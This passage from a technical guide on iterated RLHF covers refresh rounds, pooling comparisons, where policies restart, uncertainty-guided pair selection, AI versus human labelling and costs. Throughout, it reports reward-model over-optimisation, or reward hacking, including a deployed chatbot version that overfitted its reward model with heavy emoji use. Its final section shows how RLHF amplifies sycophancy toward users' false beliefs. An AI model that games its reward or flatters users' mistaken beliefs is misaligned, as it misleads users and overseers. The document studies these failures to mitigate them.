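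3. Have people compare the answers under the same written guidelines as in earlier rounds. Set aside some of the comparisons for testing.
4. Combine the rest with the comparisons from earlier rounds.
5. Train a new reward model on the combined set. Start from the same language model as before, not from the old reward model.
6. Choose where the policy restarts. It can go back to the fine-tuned model that preceded all reinforcement learning, continue from the latest policy, or start somewhere in between.
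7. Train the policy against the new reward model.
8. Audit the result, including some direct comparisons with the previous round's policy.

Each reward model has its own arbitrary zero point, so a drop in the average score after a refresh doesn't mean that the policy has got worse.

Developers often discard close calls at step 4. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, reports that Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest available preference, and weighted the rest equally. Meta's developers went further in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training only on comparisons that raters placed in the top two of four levels of preference strength. Discarding close calls removes many unreliable labels, but it probably makes the reward model less well calibrated, because training on them helps it give similar scores to answers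 that people like about equally. The test set should still include close calls.

### How developers have scheduled their rounds

The practice predates its use in training chatbots. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips, and kept collecting comparisons of the agents' latest behaviour throughout training.

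Bai and colleagues brought a roughly weekly cycle of data collection and retraining to chatbots. Their data lacked good answers, so in each round they had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so they deployed several checkpoints at once, from different rounds and stages of training.

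For *Llama 2*, Meta's developers collected 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the policy. They warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's answers change, so they gathered comparisons from the latest versions before each new round of tuning. Raters wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model. When the next batch included both the new model and its predecessor, the developers also got a human comparison of the two without extra annotation.

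The Llama 3 developers ran six rounds of collecting comparisons and training, and wrote harder prompts as the model improved. They used the reward model to pick good answers for fine-tuning, then trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses comparisons directly, without a reward model. They trained the reward model on every comparison collected so far, but for DPO they used mainly the latest batches, which better matched the policy they were training. This suggests that old comparisons can remain useful for training a reward model after they have become poorly suited to training the policy directly.

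Less public information is available about recent practice. Lambert reports in the *Preference Data* chapter of his book that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human comparisons together with the methods used to collect them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training as repeatedly updating the data and reward models, but gives no figures. When a report does mention rounds of training, they may not involve new human judgements. For example, the second round in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), which covers multilingual training, optimises the policy against a frozen judge model. The developers had trained that judge on 262,834 examples, nearly three-quarters of them from their own data in Indian languages.

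*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent account. It describes the AI characters that users chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and the company tested most versions on live users. Meta aimed for engagement rather than helpfulness or accuracy, but the project is a rare example of collecting new human comparisons over many rounds with large models.

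| Project | Schedule | Comparisons used for the reward model | Where the policy restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Roughly weekly | New ones mixed with old | The model before reinforcement learning |
| *Llama 2* | Weekly batches, five policy versions | All batches, plus public data | The base model |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Six rounds | All so far, without close calls | The pre-trained model |
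| Nie and colleagues | 15 versions in about 15 months | All so far | Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters |

Buying comparisons also constrains the schedule. According to Lambert, a smaller contract with a data company costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Teams tend to throw away more of the early batches while they work out the instructions. Data companies plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a developer can't always postpone collection when the policy isn't ready. It may then pay for comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Updates can also be far more frequent than weekly. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), where a simulator replaces the raters, an algorithm can update the policy after every 64 prompts.

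### Fresh answers or just more data

More comparisons generally improve a reward model, so a refresh round might work only because it enlarges the dataset. Bai and colleagues tested this by training two 52-billion-parameter policies, each with its own reward model, and holding the amount of comparison data fixed. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from their early models. They trained the other on about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the early models, best-of-n sampling, and policies from earlier refresh rounds. Both runs trained only for helpfulness, and all other settings were the same.

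Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture. This is the strongest evidence for collecting fresh comparisons, because people judged the policies and neither policy had the advantage of more data. But there was only one run of each kind, and the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from best-of-n answers and how much from answers by trained policies.

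Prompts can become outdated too. In a long chat, much of the prompt consists of earlier replies written by some version of the model. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. In a live test, the newer prompts raised the amount of engagement among active users by 10.6% and the breadth of engagement, which measures how regularly users engaged at all, by 1.6%. A developer who samples new answers to old conversations therefore only partly refreshes the data.

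In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) replaced the human raters with a 7-billion-parameter gold model so that they could study several complete cycles under controlled conditions. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their main proxy reward models had 70 million, though some runs used 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model chose between them. They trained a new proxy on these choices and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 other instructions. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

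In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats, and it ended up below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances. This held when the proxy learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons and the policy started again from the original fine-tuned model. The amount of data and the starting point then matched the first round, so the improvement must have come from comparing more relevant answers. That configuration had only four seeds, but the result agrees with the human experiment by Bai and colleagues.

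### Pooling old and new comparisons

Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model on three different sets of comparisons: the newest 1,000, 1,000 sampled from all rounds, and every comparison so far, which made 4,000 by the fourth round. Using every comparison gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and the advantage had appeared by the second round.

Pooling old and new comparisons could help in two ways. First, it covers a wider range of answers. In the example about length, a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons, with answers of 350 to 450 words, learns that shorter is better. If the policy then restarts from a model that writes 100 words, this reward model may push it towards answers that are too short. The older comparisons would prevent this because they cover the lengths that the policy has to pass through again.

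The other is quantity. Pooling provided up to four times as much data, and most of its benefit in this experiment probably came from that. The fixed-size sample covered all the rounds but did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, and including each instruction only once made little further difference.

So pooling old and new comparisons may also help a large developer less than it did in the experiment. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 could matter far more than going from 100,000 to 400,000. But the human judgements have already been paid for and pooling takes only some extra computing time, so a developer needs a specific reason to leave old comparisons out.

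The gold model applies the same standard in every round, but human raters' standards can change when the developer hires new raters or rewrites the guidelines. Old and new comparisons might then contradict each other. To test this, Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on all the data up to each of four dates in 2024 and checked each one against every batch. The table gives their accuracy on comparisons of replies in stored conversations.

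| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Adding new batches hardly affected accuracy on old ones. The researchers credit this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. The result suggests that pooling is safe with human data, but it doesn't show that pooling is better than training on the newest batch alone, because they don't report results for that.

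Each reward model was about 72% accurate on the latest batch it had trained on, but only 56% to 62% accurate on the next batch, which it had not seen. On comparisons from live conversations with annotators, accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%, barely better than guessing. The changing policy is one likely cause of the drop, but the characters, conversations and sampling methods may also have changed. Nie and colleagues don't explain in their account of this test how they separated training comparisons from test comparisons, and any overlap would make the drop look larger than it was.

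### Combining old reward models instead of old data

Each round leaves behind a reward model as well as a set of comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tested whether combining these models could replace pooling. With k reward models r₁ to r_k, they tried

- the average score, (r₁ + … + r_k)/k;
- the lowest score, min(r₁, …, r_k);
- a single model whose weights are the average of the k models' weights.

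With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores did no better than using the newest reward model alone, and averaging the weights helped only at intermediate distances. None of these methods matched pooling the data. Averaging the scores probably fell short because the older models had not been trained on answers like the current policy's. Their scores for such answers were less reliable, so including them could make the average less accurate than the newest model's score.

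The results were better with 160-million-parameter reward models. By the fourth round, using either the average score or the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling. Larger reward models may be better at judging answers from rounds they weren't trained on, which would make their disagreements more informative. But two sizes are too few to predict what would happen with billions of parameters.

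Combining scores also means running every old reward model throughout training, so the compute required grows with each round. Averaging the weights avoids this because it produces a single model. Neither method saves human labour, and a developer who has kept the comparisons can retrain on all of them instead. Combining models is more attractive when the old comparisons are no longer available, for instance because of a contract or privacy rule. Using several reward models trained on the same data is a separate technique with its own evidence.

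### Where the policy restarts

In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, continuing from the latest policy was the worst choice, although it looks efficient because it keeps everything the policy has learned. These policies over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies restarted from the original fine-tuned model each round, with the same method of sampling comparisons, improved every round.

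The researchers attribute the failure to the policy's loss of variety. Reinforcement learning makes better-scoring answers more likely, so it can do little to change a policy that writes almost the same thing every time. A lack of variety probably weakens the new comparisons too. If every answer ends with the same plea for help, choosing between two of them can't train the reward model to score the plea lower. The KL penalty doesn't correct the problem either, because in this set-up it measures distance from the policy at the start of the current round, so a policy that starts the round over-optimised isn't penalised for staying that way.

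Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise that blends the weights of two models:

start of this round = (1 − η) × start of last round + η × end of last round,

where η is between 0 and 1. Setting η to 1 is the same as continuing from the latest policy. The blended policies improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but they didn't catch up with the policies that restarted from the original model. Blending also failed to rescue the runs that had over-optimised most badly.

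When an audit finds over-optimisation, it is therefore safest to restart from the original fine-tuned model. Restarting from an intermediate checkpoint whose outputs people still like might save some training, but Wolf and colleagues didn't test checkpoints chosen that way.

Restarting means that every round repeats the earlier training and, in this experiment, discards whatever the policy had learned. The large projects found a way to keep some of that learning. For *Llama 2*, Meta's developers sampled many answers from the latest policy, selected those that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the base model on them to produce the next version.

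This method can lose abilities if the selection is too narrow. The third version of Llama 2 learned only from the second version's answers and became worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers then included top answers from all earlier versions, which they say fixed the problem, though they give no figures. Selected answers could also carry reward hacks into the new model, because the reward model that picks them may be the one the policy learned to exploit. Rescoring the old answers with the refreshed reward model would remove at least the hacks that people have since voted against.

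All four large projects restarted from an earlier model, but none reports a comparison with continuing from the latest policy, so their shared choice only weakly supports the simulated result. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), which updates both models without new human labels, also restarts from an earlier model to avoid overfitting from repeated training on the same data.

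### Why the gains shrink and a gap remains

Most configurations that Wolf and colleagues tested improved little after the third round, partly because each round adds the same number of comparisons to a growing pool. The second round doubles the data, while the fourth adds only a third. If the gold reward grew in proportion to √(ln M), as Aouad and colleagues found in their simulation, the second, third and fourth rounds would increase it by about 4.9%, 2.6% and 1.8%. Refreshing also can't raise the reward by more than the reward model's errors were lowering it, and those errors had already become smaller.

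This doesn't show that three rounds are always enough, because the instructions came from one fixed dataset and the small policy restarted from the same model each time. In a real product, people find new uses for the model, and a refresh round can correct errors that didn't matter before. The versions described by Nie and colleagues show no such plateau, and the fourteenth produced the largest increase in the breadth of engagement, at 8.8%. That increase can't be credited to refresh rounds alone, since the developers also added image generation and changed the training algorithm during the project. A better rule is to have people compare successive policies directly, and to stop adding rounds when the new policy no longer wins by enough to justify the cost.

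A little over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration that Wolf and colleagues tried. They also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same average and spread. The two distributions became more alike over the rounds, but within each round they diverged again as the policy moved further from its starting point. Comparing only average scores would have missed some of this mismatch.

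A refreshed reward model has been trained on the previous policy's answers. Optimising against it produces a new policy, whose answers may expose errors that no comparison has yet revealed. Wolf and colleagues connect this problem to the theory of performative prediction, which covers models that change the data they will later be used on. In that theory, a reward model is stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable model if certain conditions hold, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. With PPO, a small change in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Even a stable reward model could be wrong if the raters were consistently wrong.

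Nie and colleagues saw a serious failure after many rounds. The reward models scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. When users tried it, the breadth of engagement hardly changed and the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The developers concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model, and adjusted the annotation guidelines and the mix of data.

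They have since tried to keep the reward-model win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The next three versions stayed within this limit, and engagement recovered. Other teams shouldn't copy the exact figure, since it comes from one failure in one product, but the reasoning is sound. An unusually high reward-model win rate is a reason to collect human comparisons before continuing, particularly when the rate is high on one set of prompts and not another.

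### Applying the small-scale results to large models

The results of Wolf and colleagues' methods differed most at KL distances that many developers never reach. Their KL penalty was so weak that a policy 200 nats from its starting point lost only 0.02 points of reward. Pooling helped most between 50 and 200 nats, and the ways of combining reward models gave similar results up to about 50. The two main policies in the summarisation project stopped at 14 and 18 nats. KL accumulates over the length of an answer, so distances in different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of method will probably matter less to developers who keep the policy close to its starting point than it did in these experiments.

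Larger reward models should narrow the differences further, because they over-optimise later. But the simulated labels were perfectly consistent, which probably made refreshing the comparisons look easier than it is with human raters. The shrinking gap between proxy and gold scores shows that the proxy was learning to imitate its judge, including the judge's quirks.

The evidence is strongest for refreshing with current answers, which both the simulation and a controlled human test at 52 billion parameters support. The human evidence for pooling is good but indirect. Only the simulation directly compares restarting with continuing, but continuing from a damaged policy did so much worse there that developers should want evidence from their own audits before risking it.

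## Choosing how often to collect and which answers to compare

A developer planning refresh rounds has to decide how long to wait between collections and which of the policy's answers people should compare. Research on both questions uses "online" for two different practices, only one of which gives the reward model new information about people.

In the weaker sense, training is online if the policy writes fresh answers throughout and a reward model scores them, even if the reward model never changes. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, call their training "online RLHF", although its human judgements all came from an existing dataset of about 7,000 comparisons. In the stronger sense, people compare the fresh answers and the reward model learns from their choices. If an AI judge compares them instead, the reward model learns something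 new about the judge's preferences, not people's. "On-policy" is also used loosely. Lambert notes that in preference data it often means only that the answers came from the current family of models. A dataset can therefore be called both online and on-policy without containing any human judgements of the current policy's answers.

### Four schedules with the same simulated rater

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Seyed Mohammad Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the most direct comparison of schedules. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. They replaced human raters with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They converted its scores for each pair of answers into a Bradley-Terry probability and drew the choice at random with that probability, so close pairs got inconsistent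 labels, as they do from people. The 200,000 training prompts came in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt.

| Schedule | Answers compared | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model's | Once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy's | Every 400 batches (25,600 choices), retraining both models from their original starting points on all choices so far |
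| Continuous | Two picked at random from 16 by the current policy | After every batch of 64 |
| Continuous, guided by uncertainty | The pair, out of the same 16, whose outcome is most uncertain | After every batch of 64 |

To grade a policy, the simulator compared its answers with the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. All the other schedules beat the offline one. The uncertainty-guided schedule did best, and with fewer than 20,000 choices it matched what the offline schedule achieved with 200,000. The reward model was essential to this, as the results weren't competitive when the researchers updated the policy directly from the choices.

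This is a large effect, but the simulator both supplied the labels and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from learning the simulator's quirks faster. The offline schedule is also a poor baseline for a developer who already runs refresh rounds. The periodic schedule is closer to that developer's practice, but its first round lasted 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 the comparisons were still of the starting model's answers. The experiment doesn't show how rounds of, say, 5,000 would have done.

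The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each schedule,

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. They then extended the offline curve from 200,000 choices to a billion. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match the guided schedule grows as a power of the number that schedule uses. A 10-fold gain at 20,000 and a 1,000-fold gain at a million imply a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230-fold, and if it were 2.5, about 3,500-fold. The data give some reason to expect the advantage to grow, but hardly any to expect a particular size.

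### How uncertainty picks a pair

In the guided schedule, the reward model has its ordinary scoring head (the last few layers, which turn the network's internal representation into a score) and 100 small extra ones. Each extra head sums the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the choices. The random weights make the heads' predictions differ at first, and training brings them together where the choices provide enough evidence. Together, the extra heads increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

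For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Sample 16 answers from the current policy, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. Have each of the 100 heads predict, for every pair, the probability that the rater will prefer one answer to the other.
3. Send the rater the pair for which these 100 predictions have the highest variance.
4. Train the main head and the underlying network on the rater's choice, then train each extra head separately.

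Suppose every head gives 50% for one pair, while for another pair half the heads give 20% and half give 80%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but the variance is zero for the first and 0.09 for the second. The first pair looks like a toss-up, so another human choice would teach the reward model little. A choice on the second pair would be evidence against half of the heads. Picking pairs because their average prediction is near 50% would treat both pairs alike and use human labour on toss-ups.

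Variance in the raw scores would also be misleading. Xu, Lu and colleagues point out that the zero point is arbitrary, so two heads can give very different scores and still agree on every comparison. Measuring variance in the predicted probabilities avoids this.

The selected pairs look sensible. For a prompt asking whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative, the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing and don't need comparing. But the heads share one network and may all agree on a wrong score when an answer has a feature that the network has never learned to represent, so this kind of selection can't be relied on to find every reward hack.

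Choosing pairs for their uncertainty also produces a biased sample. People will probably agree with the reward model less often on these pairs than on the policy's answers in general, so an audit still needs pairs drawn at random.

### The late collapse of continuous training

Earlier continuous methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers could go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or delay it with a lower learning rate, but Asghari and colleagues found that either remedy gave a worse policy than their own algorithm. Their fix was to add a small positive constant, ε, to the signal that trains the policy:

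signal for answer A = P(A preferred to B) − ½ + ε.

A positive signal makes the policy more likely to write A, and a negative one makes it less likely. Each pair goes through training in both orders. If the reward model gives A a 70% chance of winning, A gets +0.20 and B gets −0.20 without the constant ε. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they get +0.25 and −0.15.

The paper shows that the constant prevented the collapse but doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that making an answer less likely doesn't control what replaces it. Some of the lost probability can go to text worse than either answer, and over thousands of updates this could ruin the policy. With the constant, training on balance makes the answers the policy already writes more likely. That might make its answers less varied, so their variety would be worth tracking.

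Continuous training never restarts the policy, yet continuing from the latest policy was the worst option in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. The two results may still be compatible, because the policy in those experiments had a whole round to exploit a fixed reward model, while in continuous training new choices correct the reward model after every batch.

### Does choosing the pairs pay off elsewhere?

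Results for selection by uncertainty were less encouraging in other experiments. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 open-weight models, applied different rules for choosing one pair per prompt, and had an AI judge label the pairs. They used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a policy with DPO. The table gives the gains over the starting model, in points out of 100.

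| Rule for choosing the pair | Reward model (RewardBench 2) | Policy (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Always a small Qwen model against a large one | 10.0 | 13.7 |

The researchers treat differences under 2 points for reward models, and under 0.8 for policies, as noise. Choosing the most uncertain pair, the rule closest to the one in the DeepMind experiment, was therefore no better than choosing at random for reward models and clearly worse for policies. Pairs with a large gap in quality did well on both, probably because the judge labels them more reliably. The pairs in the last row trained a policy well directly but made a very poor reward model, which is a reason not to choose a dataset on that basis.

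*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports equal or better results from a sixth of the data for DPO. For reward models, its methods needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full set of 60,000 chosen without them. Large gaps in quality are also much easier to find among answers from 30 models of very different ability than among sixteen answers from one policy.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested selecting pairs from the current policy's own answers, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their rule picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and it made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. With random pairs, some of that model's runs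 collapsed, and its average score on general ability tests fell by about 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge. With selected pairs, the score hardly changed.

This finding doesn't directly contradict the DeepMind result, because Oh and colleagues trained by DPO and estimated uncertainty from the policy instead of from a reward model with many heads. The extra computing time would also matter less if each label cost a dollar of human work. But AI judges or reward models supplied the labels in all three experiments, and human raters may find the selected pairs harder and make more mistakes on them, which would reduce the benefit. Random pairs from the current policy are a sound default, and a developer can get part of the benefit of selection with little extra work by discarding pairs whose answers have the same content.

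### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

An AI judge can label a comparison for a tiny fraction of what a person costs. A chapter on synthetic data from the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Extra comparisons reduce only the noise, so more AI labels can bring a reward model closer to the AI judge's judgements without bringing it any closer to people's.

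Several projects try to reserve expensive judgements for the pairs that need them. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two answers and estimate how much each pair differed from its training data. They sent unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Sending it 9% of the pairs in one benchmark raised accuracy from 87.3% to 89.2%, while sending it the same number at random gave 87.5%. The effect on a trained policy was smaller. With about 18% of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, the policy's win rate on a test with an AI judge rose from 28.1% to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when the pairs were chosen at random.

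They suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators but didn't test this. People can't answer in the middle of a training step, so a developer would have to save these pairs during training and include them in the next refresh round. The reward model would also benefit, because it would learn from the new labels. In the experiment, DeepSeek-R1's verdicts were used to train the policy but not the smaller model.

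Another approach is to have an AI label everything and have people correct the likely mistakes. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then looked for pairs where the model's preference contradicted the training label or barely matched it. They reversed the labels it contradicted most strongly, used human labels for the next most doubtful group, and retrained on these together with the AI labels that looked most likely to be correct. After several cycles, with human labels for 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward model was 89.6% accurate, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. A policy trained on the resulting labels scored higher with an AI judge than one trained entirely on "human" labels.

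The researchers had altered those human labels. They trained a reward model on existing human comparisons, then reversed the 25% of labels that conflicted with the model's predictions, in order to remove human mistakes. A policy trained on the altered labels did win more often. But the labels treated as correct were now ones that a reward model could already predict. An accuracy near 90% would be implausible against unaltered human choices, because people disagree with each other too often. The experiment supports aiming human effort at suspicious labels, but the 6% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how much human work a real project needs.

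In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used real annotators and worked on a far larger scale, cleaning up 40 million existing comparisons. Over eight iterations, people verified a small set of "gold" labels while AI judges produced a larger "silver" set. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair the model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar unverified pairs. When it got a pair right, the more confident it was, the fewer they retrieved. AI judges then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. A final stage without human annotators extended the process to the remaining data and kept 26 million comparisons.

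Liu and colleagues compared ways of filtering extra data during the first iteration, using average scores on reward model benchmarks. Filtering with AI judges alone added 0.1 points, while filtering with human annotators added 2.3. Showing the AI judges relevant human-labelled examples improved on plain AI filtering by 0.9 points.

The way the annotators worked mattered even more than their being human:

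| What annotators had | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 1.1 |
| Also a strict protocol, search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

The three groups of comparisons differed by up to 0.6 points before the test began, so the first gain could be chance, but the third is too large to be. Annotators had to make the final decision themselves, but their labels partly reflected AI help, which could introduce an AI judge's bias. The scores also come from benchmarks of other models' answers, not from policies trained against the reward model. Even so, a developer with money to spare might do better to spend it on more time and tools for raters than on an elaborate system for choosing pairs.

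### What a comparison costs

Few projects publish what they pay for comparisons of chatbot answers, but related work gives a rough guide. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports paying crowdworkers about $18 an hour for tasks that included rating which of two answers they preferred. At that wage, a three-minute comparison costs about 90 cents.

Discarding unusable labels can more than double the cost of collecting them. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), where crowdworkers judged uses of the word "they", 100 labels cost $40.98, but the researchers discarded so many that 100 usable ones cost $93.33. At the same discard rate, the 90-cent comparison would cost about $2. Simple labels cost much less than that, and expert judgements much more. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts the cost of a hate-speech label on a TikTok comment at 8.3 cents from a person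 and 0.1 cents from GPT-5.2. *JudgmentBench* (2026) values about 3,070 expert judgements of legal work, half of them comparisons, at $48,500, or nearly $16 each.

An AI comparison costs very little, even for long documents. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) reports a cost of $0.0046 per comparison of two scientific proposals. At that price, 28,000 AI labels cost about $130, so a developer's concern is whether the labels are good enough rather than whether they are affordable.

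### One large collection or several small ones

Suppose a developer has $60,000 and pays $2 per usable comparison. Each round also has a fixed cost of $4,000, with $1,400 for an audit of 700 comparisons and $2,600 for computing and staff time, so more rounds leave less money for training data. The last column applies the √(ln M) rule from the simulation by Aouad and colleagues.

| Rounds | Fixed costs | Training comparisons | Per round | Achievable reward, relative to one round |
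|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 100% |
| 3 | $12,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 99.2% |
| 6 | $24,000 | 18,000 | 3,000 | 97.8% |
| 10 | $40,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 94.8% |

Going from one round to three leaves 4,000 fewer comparisons, but by this rule that lowers the achievable reward by less than 1%. Two-thirds of the comparisons then cover answers from policies that have already trained against a reward model, whereas a single collection covers only the starting model's answers. The rule doesn't account for this freshness, so three rounds are better if the fresher comparisons gain more than the reward lost. The controlled human test by Bai and colleagues suggests that they would.

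Ten rounds are harder to justify because they lose nearly two-thirds of the data and the first reward model would learn from only 1,000 comparisons, which was too few in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues found that correcting labels over several iterations improved accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with correcting them all at once. Splitting the budget into finer batches brought no clear further benefit, and they recommend about two.

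The rounds needn't be equal, since the early batches contain more waste and the last ones best match the final policy. Splitting the 24,000 comparisons into rounds of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 would spend most of the money on the later rounds, where the labels are likely to be most useful.

Continuous collection changes this calculation because it adjusts the existing models instead of retraining them, so each update has almost no fixed cost. If the tenfold saving held with human raters, 20,000 comparisons at $2 each would replace 200,000 and save $360,000. But the developer would need to keep the latest policy available throughout and, for quick updates, have 64 raters working at once. The 20,000 comparisons would produce 313 updates, any of which could train the models on a batch of careless labels before anyone had checked them. A team without that infrastructure can start with three rounds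 and shorten the interval between them if audits show that agreement drops sharply before each refresh.

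## When the human judgements are themselves wrong

Fresh comparisons bring a reward model closer to what raters choose, but raters sometimes choose badly. If 60% of them pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, a perfectly calibrated reward model predicts that 60% and gives the wrong answer the higher score. An audit with similar raters will not reveal the error, because their choices will match the model's predictions.

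Raters' mistakes are often systematic. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, particular formatting and agreement with the user, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds a preference for fluent answers that are wrong. Checking that raters agree doesn't remove these biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters work under shared conditions, which can bias them all in the same way. If a tight deadline makes everyone favour the answer that looks right at a glance, agreement may even go up.

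### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when raters have a slight taste for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They assume an ideal reward model that reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly. For a given prompt, the average score of agreeing answers then exceeds that of correcting answers by

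reward gap = the average, over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, of ln [ P(raters choose the agreeing answer) / P(raters choose the correcting answer) ].

If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every such pair, the gap is 0.20. Suppose that all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another. Ideal training with a KL penalty of weight c then multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(gap/c). For a policy that starts by agreeing half the time, this gives:

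| Weight of the KL penalty | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

Best-of-8 sampling would pick an agreeing answer 99.6% of the time, because it does so whenever at least one of the eight agrees. The effect would usually be weaker in practice, since real answers differ in many other ways that affect their scores. But more comparisons from the same raters wouldn't reduce it, because the reward model in this example already matches their judgements exactly.

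The formula averages log-odds, so a few lopsided judgements can outweigh many mild ones. If raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten and correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. A developer who looked only at the overall average would therefore miss a large minority of prompts where training makes the answers worse.

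### How much raters favour agreement

Agreeing with a user is often right, so a preference for answers that agree isn't necessarily a bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three sets of human comparisons. An AI grader rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which people chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they chose the one that agreed less.

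| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
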